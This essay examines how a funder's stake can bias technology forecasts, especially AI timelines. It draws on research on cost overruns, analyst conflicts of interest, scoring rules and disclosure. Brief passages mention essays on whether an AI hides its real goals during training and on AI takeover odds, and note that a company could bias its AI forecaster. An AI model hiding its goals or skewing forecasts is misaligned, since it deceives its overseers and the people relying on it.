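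There is little sign that Open Philanthropy changed its published forecasts for strategic reasons. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, recalls that close advisers to its staff had median timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017, and that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than the dates in Cotra's report. This gap could mean that the organisation's public dates were later than its private ones. But another commenter remembers Cotra acknowledging in footnotes that advisers she respected had shorter timelines, so the report apparently didn't hide the disagreement. Karnofsky also says that his published probabilities were what he believed.

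Motivated reasoning is much harder to rule out, because Bio Anchors left so much to judgement. Its lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion. Kokotajlo changed each setting in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he found most plausible and got a median of about 2030, 20 years earlier than hers. Yudkowsky asked what use a method was if it could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, and suspected that people started with an intuition and looked for settings to match. Kokotajlo thought that playing with the model had changed his intuitions rather than the reverse, but he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. A preference could have shifted Cotra's median by several years in either direction without her noticing, and we can't tell which from the stakes in the table.

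## How can this bias be detected?

A test for bias needs an observable substitute for F₀, the date a forecaster would have given without a stake. F₀ itself can't be observed, since nobody can rerun, for example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast with a researcher whose employer made no grants. One option is to assume that honest errors average zero and check whether the actual errors do. The others are to compare the forecaster with people who have no stake, with the same person before they had one, or with what that person says and does in private. Much of the best evidence on how these tests work comes from railway planners and stock analysts, because large numbers of their forecasts can be checked against outcomes.

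### Do the errors lean one way?

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared the final costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels with the estimates available at the time of the decision to build. They argued that if the errors had been honest, about as many projects would have cost less than estimated as cost more, but 86% cost more. The average overrun was 28%, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

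The estimates hadn't improved in 70 years either. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that better data and methods should have reduced technical mistakes over that time, and that planners who were merely optimistic should have learned from experience. They concluded that the best explanation was lying to get projects approved, though they didn't claim to have final proof.

Optimism was probably dismissed too quickly as an explanation. The students in the mock lawsuit who heard about their bias did nothing to correct it, and a planner whose railways take ten years to build may see only two or three finished in a career, and so has few chances to learn from past forecasts.

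Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, found a bigger gap in the argument, which is that choosing projects by their estimates can produce overruns even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three possible tunnels would each cost £100 million, and honest engineers estimate £80 million, £100 million and £120 million. The errors average zero. A government that builds the tunnel with the lowest estimate will still pay £100 million, an overrun of 25%. Nobody builds the tunnel with the £120 million estimate, so nobody observes the error that would have balanced the average.

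To see how large this effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the published costs and benefits as true, added random errors that were unbiased across the whole list, and picked the 100 projects that then seemed to offer the most benefit for their cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than estimated. With a standard deviation of 50%, the overrun was about 30%, slightly more than Flyvbjerg and colleagues had found in real projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that some planners lie, but argue that overruns alone can't prove it.

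It is hard to find a pattern in the overruns that favours lying over selection as the explanation, or the reverse. On average, railways cost 45% more than estimated and roads 20% more. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that road planners have less reason to lie, because most American highway money is allocated by formula, while large rail projects more often have to win a vote. But selection also predicts larger overruns where competition is fiercer, since the winner then needs an estimate that happens to fall further below the true cost.

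Timelines have the same problem when a foundation funds whichever field is forecast to succeed soonest. However, a technology the foundation turned down may still be developed with someone else's money, whereas a rejected tunnel never has a final cost. A researcher who kept the foundation's estimates for every field it considered could eventually check whether they were already biased before the foundation made its choice.

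### Comparing people with different stakes

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank runs the sale for a fee. The bank also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 "buy" recommendations, 112 from analysts at the bank that had led the sale and 102 from analysts elsewhere.

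A year after the recommendation, shares recommended by the company's own bank had done 5.3% worse than those of companies of similar size, while shares recommended by other banks had done 13.1% better. This is strong evidence against the idea that the company's own bank gives better advice because it knows the company best.

To check whether the banks with clients to promote had employed worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each of 14 large banks' recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other banks' clients. At 12 of the banks, the recommendations did better when another bank had run the sale. If the client relationship made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

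This check doesn't rule out other explanations. A company may choose the bank that sincerely thinks most highly of it, in which case the favourable opinion came before the fee. Analysts may also grow attached to a company while preparing it for sale. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals whether strategic bias or honest selection better explained the results, and 23 chose strategic bias. Those 23 included 10 of the 13 investment bankers, who had nothing to gain by saying so. But these were opinions about other people's motives, and sincere attachment wasn't among the answers they could choose.

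The two groups of analysts also mostly recommended different companies. Only 41 of the 391 received "buy" recommendations from both their own bank and another one. An outside analyst could pick the most promising of several hundred new companies, while the bank's own analyst was under pressure to cover a client. Some of the gap may therefore reflect which companies each group recommended.

Timelines have an advantage here, because any number of people can forecast the same event. If F₁ is the date from a forecaster with a stake and F₂ the date from one without, the difference between their signed errors is

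(T − F₁) − (T − F₂) = F₂ − F₁.

The arrival date T cancels out, so a researcher can measure the gap before the technology arrives. But as with the energy elicitations, the gap doesn't show which forecaster is closer to the truth, or whether the forecasts differ because of the stake or because of knowledge.

### Watching a stake change

When a reform removes forecasters' stake in what they predict, researchers can compare the same people's forecasts from before and after it. In December 2002 American regulators announced a $1.435 billion settlement with ten large investment banks over biased research, and finalised it in April 2003. The settlement and related rules stopped the banks from tying analysts' pay to investment banking deals.

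Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, analyzed about 1.6 million forecasts of company earnings for 1996 to 2006. Forecasts of annual earnings per share were too high by an average of 1.97% of the share price just before the settlement and 0.41% afterwards. For a $50 share, the average overestimate fell from about 99 cents to about 21 cents.

A simple before-and-after comparison can still mislead. In October 2000, an earlier reform stopped companies from giving private information to favoured analysts, which removed one reason to flatter managers. The average bias then rose from 1.72% to 1.97%, but a recession had begun and profits were unexpectedly poor. After allowing for this and other differences, Hovakimian and Saenyasiri estimated that the rule had cut the bias by 0.24 percentage points.

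The fall after the settlement was about as large at banks that hadn't taken part in it. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri suggest that these banks feared similar investigations, and several of the new rules applied to them too. Both explanations are plausible, but something unrelated to the reforms could also have made all analysts more cautious.

Guan, Lu and Wong (2011), in *Conflict-of-Interest Reforms and Investment Bank Analysts’ Research Biases*, dealt with this problem by comparing ten banks in the settlement with independent research firms, which had no investment banking business to protect. They scored each analyst by taking the share of rivals who were less favourable about the same companies and subtracting the share who were more favourable. A positive score means that the analyst was more optimistic than most.

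| Group | Score, 1998–2001 | Score, 2004–2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks in the settlement | −0.015 | −0.071 | −0.056 |
| Independent research firms | 0.030 | 0.059 | +0.029 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.085 |

Subtracting one change from the other removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. The remaining difference suggests that the reforms made the banks' recommendations less optimistic. Before the reforms, the two groups' scores hadn't differed significantly, so a researcher who compared them only then could have concluded that the banks were unbiased.

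When Guan and colleagues applied the same method to earnings forecasts, they found no significant change in the banks' relative optimism. This fits the earlier finding that everyone's earnings forecasts improved together. If the reforms caused that improvement, they affected the comparison group too, and subtracting that group's change hid the effect on the banks. A comparison group is useful only if the change in stake doesn't affect its forecasts.

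When forecasters lose their stake in an outcome, they can also lose knowledge about it. Guan and colleagues found that the investment banks' earnings forecasts became less accurate after the reforms. Similarly, a funder who leaves a field might lose both a bias and contact with well-informed scientists, and their forecasts could get worse.

Researchers can look for bias when forecasters gain a stake as well as when they lose one. Mola and Guidolin (2007), in *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism*, found that analysts tended to give a stock frequent, favourable ratings after their own firm's funds had bought it. These analysts were in a similar position to a funder who has just entered a field. But the analysts and fund managers may both have thought well of the company before the funds bought its stock.

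Forecasts made before the forecaster had a stake can help to show whether the stake or the optimism came first. Ergungor, Madureira and colleagues (2011), in *Banking Relationships and Sell-Side Research*, studied analysts whose bank lent money to the companies they covered. These analysts were too optimistic about long-term growth both before and after the loan. The loan therefore can't have created the whole bias, although a bank hoping to win a company's business might already have had a reason to flatter it.

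In December 2025 the SEC, the American markets regulator, agreed to end the settlement's remaining requirements, subject to court approval, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement*. Undoing a reform can provide a second test, because the bias should return if the stake does. This case is unlikely to be as clear a test, because the wider rules on research have changed since the settlement. Robert Cook, the head of FINRA, which oversees American brokers, explains in *Time to Move On* that the regulator acted because of that change.

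To test whether funding a field biases a funder's forecasts, a researcher would need the funder's dated forecasts of the same event from before and after the first grant, and forecasts from the same dates by similar people who didn't fund the field. Suppose a donor's median forecast is 2050 before he starts funding a field and 2058 two years later. Over the same period, the median for donors who considered the field but funded something else moves from 2050 to 2053. News that reached everyone explains three of the eight years, and funding the field may explain the other five.

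Those five years would still include the effect of whatever the donor learned from his scientists. Giving the other donors the same briefings would help separate that effect from the effect of his stake. It would also help if he had started funding the research for a reason unrelated to when he expected it to succeed. A foundation that moved staff between programmes by lottery would provide excellent evidence, since nobody would have joined a programme because they were already hopeful about it.

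Neither funder examined here provides such evidence. Paul Allen has no known forecast from before 2003, and Karnofsky's dated probabilities begin in the year Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. Someone who wants to test the next large donor for bias could ask for a forecast before the first grant.

### What people say in private and do with their money

If a forecaster gives one date in public and another in private, at least one of them probably isn't what the forecaster believes. The planning researcher Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American public transport projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount that many planners told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered the forecast costs and raised the forecast passenger numbers for an elected official who wanted a project to start.

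These interviews are much better evidence of lying than the overruns, because they are about what people knew when they made the forecasts. But the sample was small, and Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Some forecasters also told him they kept estimates low to save public money, since contractors would spend whatever the budget allowed. So a strategic forecast can have a public-spirited motive, such as wanting to avoid starting a race to build AI.

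Anonymous surveys can apply the same test to more people, but only if the researcher can match each private answer to the same person's public one. Most of the eight researchers who drew private curves for Toby Ord in 2017 had published nothing to compare the curves with. Anonymity is also weak on a small panel, because colleagues can guess who gave an unusual answer. And the test can't detect motivated reasoning, which biases the private answer too.

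Forecasters who bet on a date they don't believe can expect to lose money. Kurzweil's $10,000 bet with Mitch Kapor is therefore some evidence that he believed his date for human-level AI, though the sum was small compared with the reputation he had already staked on it. Refusing to bet is weaker evidence that a forecaster is insincere. A bet on 2060 ties up money for decades, and a person who expects AI to transform the economy, or to kill everyone, may see little point in winning money afterwards.

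Investments usually involve larger sums, but they are harder to interpret because people also invest to protect themselves. Suppose the spinal-cord donor, who says publicly that implants won't work for decades, buys shares in an implant company. Each share costs £3 and will be worth £10 if implants succeed by 2040 and nothing if they don't. An investor who cares only about the average return would buy if the chance of success, p, were above 30%.

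The donor has another reason to buy. If implants succeed, his institute will lose its purpose, and he will need money to retrain its scientists. Say that a pound is worth twice as much to him in that case. A share then gains him 2 × £7 if implants succeed and loses him £3 if they fail, so he should buy whenever

14p > 3(1 − p),

which is true if p is above about 18%. At 20%, he could honestly tell a journalist that implants will probably fail and still buy the shares that afternoon. The purchase is a hedge, an investment that pays off when something else goes badly.

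A donor worried about AI could hold shares in AI companies as a hedge, to have more to give away if the danger arrives early. Even when shares aren't bought as a hedge, buying them shows only that the buyer thinks they are worth more than their price. An investor who expects AGI in 2040, which is early by most people's standards, may still sell if share prices already reflect an expectation of AGI in 2035.

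### Most dates haven't come due

Planners and analysts learn how wrong they were within years, and often months. Most timelines can't be scored yet, and the ones that can are a misleading sample because early dates come due first. By December 2026, a forecast of AGI by 2025 had failed, but no one could yet have shown that a forecast of 2070 was too early. Anyone who looked only at expired dates would conclude that forecasters are always too optimistic, even if the full set of forecasts was unbiased.

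One way around this is to ask about events that the long forecast depends on. The spinal-cord donor could give probabilities that an implant will let a paralysed patient stand unaided by 2030, that a regulator will approve a larger trial, and that nerve cells will regrow across a gap of a certain size. Dozens of such forecasts would have results within a few years. If he kept underrating the implants and overrating the nerve cells, compared with equally informed people, that would be a reason to suspect his longer forecast too.

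A good record on short-range forecasts is weaker evidence that long-range forecasts are unbiased. Ergungor and colleagues found that once a loan began, the lending bank's analysts predicted near-term earnings more accurately than other analysts did, but were still too optimistic about long-term growth. The loan may have given them better information about the next few quarters, while hope or flattery may have had more influence on their long-term forecasts. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri also found that the bias in earnings forecasts grew by 0.14% of the share price for each extra month ahead. Their forecasts went only two years ahead, so that figure can't be extended to 2060, but the trend is a reason to worry about bias in longer forecasts.

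Bias can also be detected early from how a funder revises his forecasts. Suppose the donor gives implants a 30% chance of success by 2040, and a trial will soon report. If he thinks good and bad results are equally likely, and would move to 45% after a good one, he should move to 15% after a bad one, so that the average stays at 30%. If he would rise only to 35% but still fall to 15%, the average is 25%, and his forecast will tend to drift downwards. Over many trials, an observer could detect this drift before anyone knew whether implants would succeed by 2040.

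Stock analysts' forecasts drifted in this way. Before the settlement, they started too high about two years ahead and came down steadily as the results approached. An investor who noticed the pattern could have predicted the next revision, which shouldn't be possible if forecasters are using everything they know.

A predicted date can move later even if the forecaster has made no mistake. A forecaster who gives a technology a 5% chance of arriving each year has a median arrival date about 13 years away. If ten years pass without it, the median is still about 13 years away, so the predicted date has moved ten years later. Repeated moves to earlier dates are harder to explain without a mistake, and AI forecasters have made several since 2020. But most of these forecasters were reacting to the same few surprises, so their moves provide few separate pieces of evidence.

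Comparing how people with and without a stake respond to the same news is more informative. If a striking new AI system leads independent forecasters to move their forecasts five years earlier, but a funder with a stake in late dates moves theirs only one year, the funder may be resisting the evidence or may have already expected the result. A prediction the funder made the month before would show which.

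### How many forecasts would it take?

A ten-year miss is large for a forecast of five years and small for one of sixty, so it makes sense to measure errors as ratios. Let the error be

ln(actual wait ÷ forecast wait),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a forecaster expects a technology in 20 years and it takes 30, the error is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive error still means that the forecast was too early.

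To work out how many resolved forecasts a researcher would need to detect this bias, suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 1, so that missing by a factor of 2.7 is not unusual. Suppose also that a stake shifts the average error by 0.3, which is a factor of 1.35. That shift would turn an unbiased forecast of 20 years into one of 27 or 15, depending on the direction of the bias.

With n independent forecasts from people with the stake and n from people without it, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/n). By the usual 5% standard, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So

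0.3 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n),

which gives n = 2 × (2.8/0.3)², or about 174 resolved forecasts in each group.

| Shift in average error | Effect on the wait | Resolved forecasts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Factor of 1.11 | About 1,570 |
| 0.3 | Factor of 1.35 | About 174 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 1.65 | About 63 |
| 0.69 | Factor of 2 | About 33 |

The forecasts have to be independent, and 174 forecasts of AGI are far from independent, because nearly all of them will be too early if AGI arrives late. The researcher needs forecasts of many different technologies.

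Having both groups forecast the same technologies considerably reduces the number of technologies needed, because the surprises they share cancel out. If the errors of two people forecasting the same technology have a correlation of 0.8, about 35 technologies are enough, with one forecaster from each group per technology. Such a study is feasible, and researchers could measure the gap between the groups' forecasts before any of the technologies arrived. They still couldn't separate the effect of having a stake from differences in knowledge.

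### Why one funder is so hard to judge

A single funder might have four resolved forecasts, each for a different technology. Even if a researcher knew exactly what average error to expect from people without a stake, the funder's average error would have a standard error of 0.5. A shift of 0.3 would then produce a significant result only about 9% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected from an unbiased funder. Only a very large bias would be detectable, one that made the forecast waits wrong by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

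A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the funder is unbiased, because it is compatible with a bias that doubles every wait. Even a significant result doesn't show what caused the bias, which could be selection or an honest mistake. Karnofsky's forecasts from 2016, 2021 and 2025 all concern the arrival of transformative AI, so they won't count as three separate results when it arrives.

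Direct evidence of what people knew and intended is more useful for judging an individual forecaster. Michaely and Womack quote an internal memo from the bank Morgan Stanley, which set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". That memo is better evidence about Morgan Stanley than any average across 14 banks. A funder's emails, early drafts or private forecasts could be just as informative, but most funders never publish them. For most named forecasters, we can only estimate roughly how much their stake could have mattered.

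### A checklist for one forecaster

1. Write down the exact event, the assumptions behind the date, and whether it is a median, a most likely year or a probability.
2. List what the forecaster could gain or lose and predict the direction of the bias, preferably before looking at the date.
3. Look for a forecast from before the stake began, and for people in a similar position who never acquired it.
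4. Compare the date with answers to the same question, given at about the same time, by people who know as much but have less to gain.
5. Check private forecasts, bets and investments against the public date, and ask whether each investment could be a hedge.
6. Score any short-range forecasts that have come due, and count how many separate events they cover.
7. See whether the forecaster responds as strongly to unwelcome news as to welcome news.
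8. Ask how the forecast reached you, since funders choose hopeful fields and journalists choose striking dates.
9. Give the possible bias as a range of years, and include zero unless the evidence rules it out.

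## What reduces the bias?

A funder with only four resolved forecasts can't tell how biased it is, so to improve its forecasts it has to change how it makes them. Which change will help depends on how the funder's stake biases the forecast. Penalties for dishonesty discourage deliberately skewed forecasts, but they don't help a funder who sincerely believes a convenient date. Good counterarguments might help that funder. If everyone he consults joined the field because they were already hopeful, he also needs to hear from people outside it.

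### Paying people to disagree

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead announced the competition and wrote that better answers could stop the fund from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars. He published his own probabilities and stated how far an argument would have to move them to win a prize.

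| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| Extinction or similar catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if it arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

Because the numbers were public, the fund couldn't read a persuasive essay and then say it had thought so all along, but it could still refuse to be persuaded. Beckstead admitted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would acknowledge a mistake. He therefore asked Good Judgment to choose a panel of superforecasters to review well-regarded entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the large prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least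 $200,000.

The thresholds favoured people arguing for later dates. Suppose the evidence eventually moves an unbiased reader from 20% to either 10% or 45%. The reader's expected future probability has to equal the present one, as with the implant trial, so if x is the chance of ending at 45%,

45x + 10(1 − x) = 20,

which gives x = 2/7. This reader would pay someone who argued for a later date about 71% of the time. The thresholds for catastrophe give the same result. An honest judge could easily award most of the money to one side.

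The competition also gave every entrant a financial reason to disagree with Beckstead, as he conceded in a footnote. He partly offset this with a $200,000 prize for a new standard reference on any of the questions, which someone who shared his views could win. A critic who is paid to disagree can still have a sound argument, but the disagreement itself is weak evidence that he is wrong.

Nobody learned whether the scheme worked. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

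Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version in 2023. Under its published rules, an anonymous panel of its employees would judge the essays, and two-thirds of the score would depend on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The panelists put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%, and the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 between about 5% and 50%.

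*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 entries, six of which shared $225,000. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 persuasion tournament, which the funder considered the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

### Did only sceptics win?

In the comments under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complains that all the money predictably went to critiques arguing for later dates and lower risk, when the truth lay in the other direction. Readers can check his claim about where the money went against the winning entries.

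Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that if investors expected AI to transform the economy or kill everyone within 30 years, they would save less and interest rates would be much higher than they were. They concluded that either the markets were badly wrong or such AI was not close.

Three more argued that the risk from AI is lower. Quintin Pope disputed that human evolution is evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outpace the methods that keep it safe. David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI will by default hide its real goals during training. Alex Bates argued that common estimates of the danger are too high because they handle uncertainty badly.

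The last two are harder to classify. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained only to imitate people would probably not cause extinction, and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) later developed this argument. It covers only AI trained purely by imitation, whereas the leading language models are also trained with rewards. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that a common safeguard for such systems can fail.

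*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) looks for past events comparable to the arrival of superhuman AI. Depending on the comparison, it gives AGI a 5 to 60% chance of taking over the resources people now control, with an average of roughly 16 to 26%. After this work, Freitas-Groff considered extinction less likely but AI more important than before.

| Winner | Prize | Direction of the argument |
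|---|---|---|
| Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | $50,000 | Later date |
| Pope | $50,000 | Lower risk |
| Wheaton | $37,500 | Lower risk |
| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Mixed |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Lower risk, for one kind of AI |
| Bates | $25,000 | Lower risk |

Of the $225,000, $187,500 (83%) went to arguments for later dates or lower risk, and none went to an argument for earlier dates or plainly higher risk. Counting the persuasion tournament, whose superforecasters expected slower progress and less danger than Open Philanthropy did, raises the share to 87.5% of $300,000. Yudkowsky exaggerates slightly when he says "all", but he is right about the direction. His complaint is weaker on timelines, because only one of the six essays was mainly about them.

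Commenting on Open Philanthropy's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schukraft wrote that the contest sought the best challenges to the organisation's views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of the risks. This only partly answers the complaint, because a judge who gives AGI by 2043 a 20% chance can be too low as well as too high, and the rules rewarded a change in either direction. One reader pointed to an essay by Marius Hobbhahn that corrected Bio Anchors towards earlier dates and did not win a prize.

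How strongly the results suggest bias depends on the entries the judges had to choose from. If the strong entries were evenly split, unbiased judges would have a 1 in 32 chance of picking only sceptical entries for the five winners with a clear direction. If 80% of the strong entries were sceptical, the chance would be about 1 in 3. Nobody seems to have published the actual share. Yudkowsky also says the outcome was obvious in advance, which would be much better evidence if he had written down the prediction before the announcement.

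The essay on interest rates drew the most criticism from readers. Several thought investors obviously weren't taking AGI seriously in early 2023, so their lack of concern was weak evidence of when it would arrive. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post adds that Open Philanthropy's advisers earned unusually high returns by betting that AI would progress faster than markets expected. If so, people close to the funder had already bet against the premise of an essay that won its top prize.

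The contest's most disappointing result, as a remedy for bias, is how little it changed the judges' views. Schukraft said readers shouldn't assume the winning entries had moved those views "a ton". The judges may have already known the best arguments, or they may have explained them away. An outside jury like the Future Fund's might have shown which. Schukraft says Open Philanthropy considered outside judges but decided that outsiders would find it harder to represent its point of view. He also expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic outlook, so the contest probably did little about selection effects.

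### Buying forecasts from outsiders

A funder can also have the forecasts made by people with no stake in its grants. This removes distortions from the funder's strategy and motivated reasoning, and it reduces selection effects if the forecasters come from outside the field.

Open Philanthropy tried this in 2019, when it commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of events. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each, Prieto found where the true value fell in the forecast's probability distribution. If the forecasts were unbiased, about a tenth of the true values should fall in each tenth of the distribution.

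Prieto found no evidence of bias across all the questions combined. But the forecasters had underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out. A funder who looked only at the overall result would have missed both errors. It is unclear which error matters more for a timeline. Some of the computing questions were about general supercomputers, and several of the fastest of those don't contain the kind of chip used for AI.

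The forecasts were not very accurate, despite the prize money. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all comparable questions on Metaculus. Spreading probability evenly over the whole range would score zero. The AI questions may have been harder. Forecasts roughly two years ahead were no less accurate than those under one year, which is mildly encouraging, but that finding can't be extended to forecasts for 2060.

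These forecasters were also less independent of the funder than they might seem. One of Yudkowsky's commenters thinks Metaculus attracts an unusual number of people who work in AI or worry about it, and suggests that this is why its AI forecasts beat those of superforecasters, who were less involved in AI and badly underestimated progress. A funder that had adopted the superforecasters' dates in 2022 would have kept its own stake out of the forecast, but the forecast would probably have been less accurate.

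AI systems now offer cheaper outside forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best of these systems were about as accurate on ForecastBench as the median forecast from superforecasters.

An AI system has no financial stake in its forecasts, but the company that trained it does. That company could train it to give answers that please investors, or could bias it by accident, for example by training it on optimistic essays by the company's staff. Good scores on questions that resolve within months don't rule this out, because a system could forecast elections well and still be biased about AGI. Asking systems from several rival companies, and from developers who publish their models, would help if their biases differ, but they may not, since every AI company gains if people expect AI to succeed.

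Unlike with a human donor, though, researchers can give these systems the same evidence twice, once with the name and interests of the foundation that is asking and once without. Any consistent difference between the forecast dates is the effect of including that information. The test would miss biases from training, because they would appear in both answers.

### Paying for accuracy

If the funder's own staff produce the forecast, it can pay them to be honest. A proper scoring rule does this by ensuring that forecasters expect their best result when they report what they believe, as *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* explains. The neuroscience experiment *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* used a common version:

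points = 100 × [1 − (outcome − stated probability)²].

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the donor funding spinal-cord research privately thinks an implant has a 30% chance of working by 2030, but wants the public to think the chance is lower.

| Probability he states | Points if the implant works | Points if it doesn't | Average, given his 30% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
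| 10% | 19 | 99 | 75 |
| 30% | 51 | 91 | 79 |
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |

He scores 79 points on average if he reports his true belief, and 4 fewer if he reports a number 20 percentage points higher or lower. In general, misstating a belief by d percentage points lowers the average score by d²/100 points.

A scoring rule that started at 100 points and subtracted the gap between the stated probability and the outcome would not be proper, because it would reward exaggeration. Someone who believed an event was 70% likely would average 58 points by saying 70% and 70 points by saying 100%.

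Even under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster with a stake in the answer can gain by exaggerating. If every percentage point lower is worth 0.2 points to the donor, he does best by saying 20%, which gains him 2 points from his stake and loses him 1 for accuracy. Doubling the payment for accuracy would only halve the exaggeration, to 5 percentage points. A foundation could plausibly pay enough to outweigh a junior analyst's wish to please the director, but it would struggle to outweigh a billionaire's attachment to thirty years of grants.

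The rule also works only if people care solely about their average score. In the table, a forecast of 50% guarantees 75 points, which may appeal to a donor who hates to lose. *Lossed in translation* reports that proper rules don't get honest answers from people who dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Its adjusted rule, which rescales the losses, produced more truthful reports in an experiment with 183 people in Amsterdam.

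Paying people for accuracy can correct a sincere but wrong belief only if it makes them think harder, and the evidence that it does is poor. *Rational Expectations of Own Performance* (Clark and Friesen, 2003) asked students in New Zealand to predict how many of ten rounds they would win in two contests, one at decoding words and the other at finding the highest point on a hidden surface. Some students earned points for accurate predictions under a quadratic rule, and others earned nothing for accuracy. The payment had no detectable effect on the average error or on how widely the errors varied.

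That incentive was weak, however, because a prediction that was wrong by two rounds reduced the score by only a fifth of a point, while winning a round added two points. *Reducing cheap talk?*, in which people judged their own memory and were paid under a linear rule that was not strictly proper, also found only inconclusive evidence that payment helped. Mayraz found that larger bonuses did not reduce wishful thinking about wheat prices. Together, these experiments suggest that modest payments mostly fail to change what people believe.

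Another difficulty is that people who forecast their own success can influence the result. A donor paid for correctly predicting that his implant trial would fail could make it fail by cutting its budget. Clark and Friesen guarded against this by making each win worth more to students than any gain in accuracy from losing on purpose, and they found no sign that students did this. A foundation would have to do the same, or ask its staff to forecast only projects they don't control.

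These problems get worse the longer the donor has to wait for payment. If each point is worth £10, saying 10% instead of 30% costs him £40 on average. But if he won't be paid until 2060, and money earns 5% a year, that £40 is worth less than £8 to him in 2026. He may also reasonably doubt that anyone will be around to pay.

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* used surrogate scoring to reward forecasts of whether findings would replicate. This method estimates each person's accuracy from other people's answers, so forecasters can be paid before anyone knows the outcome. For forecasts of when research will succeed, it would work only if the other forecasters were not all biased in the same direction. The four highest-ranked people in each batch also shared fixed prizes, and prizes for rank can tempt forecasters to give answers that stand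 out.

### Disclosing the stake

The most common remedy is to disclose the forecaster's stake in the research. Disclosure is supposed to let listeners discount the forecast, and perhaps to embarrass the forecaster into being more careful, but it doesn't change the forecast directly.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest reduces bias. Participants guessed how much money was in jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars closely suggested an amount. When the experimenters paid advisers for the participants' accuracy, the suggestions averaged about $16. When they paid advisers for the participants' high guesses instead, the suggestions averaged about $20 if the participants didn't know about that payment and about $24 if they did.

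Listeners discounted the advice more when they knew about the payment, but not by enough to make up for the advisers' extra exaggeration. They earned less than listeners who didn't know about the payment. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, as in the earlier model of strategic forecasting, and may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

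Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners could punish advisers. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that it could make advisers less biased in professions where the norm is to put clients first. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and they were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it.

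Compared with the people advised in the coin experiment, a funder's readers are better able to check a forecast, because they can compare its date with many others, but less able to punish the forecaster, especially if they are its grantees. Readers also can't tell from a disclosed stake how far to adjust the forecast. Karnofsky's disclosure of his wife's Anthropic shares suggests a motive for an early date, but readers can't tell from it whether to add one year or ten. Funders should still disclose their stakes, since hiding them would make it harder for others to look for bias, but readers shouldn't take disclosure as a sign that the forecast is sound.

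### Asking the question differently

Some of the easiest remedies change what forecasters think about before they answer. Savage and colleagues, whose 2021 paper warned of experts' overconfidence, propose alternating between two groups. Specialists judge the technology, people who know about regulation, markets and adoption respond, and the specialists revise their forecasts. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on these influences gave wider ranges than those who received no help.

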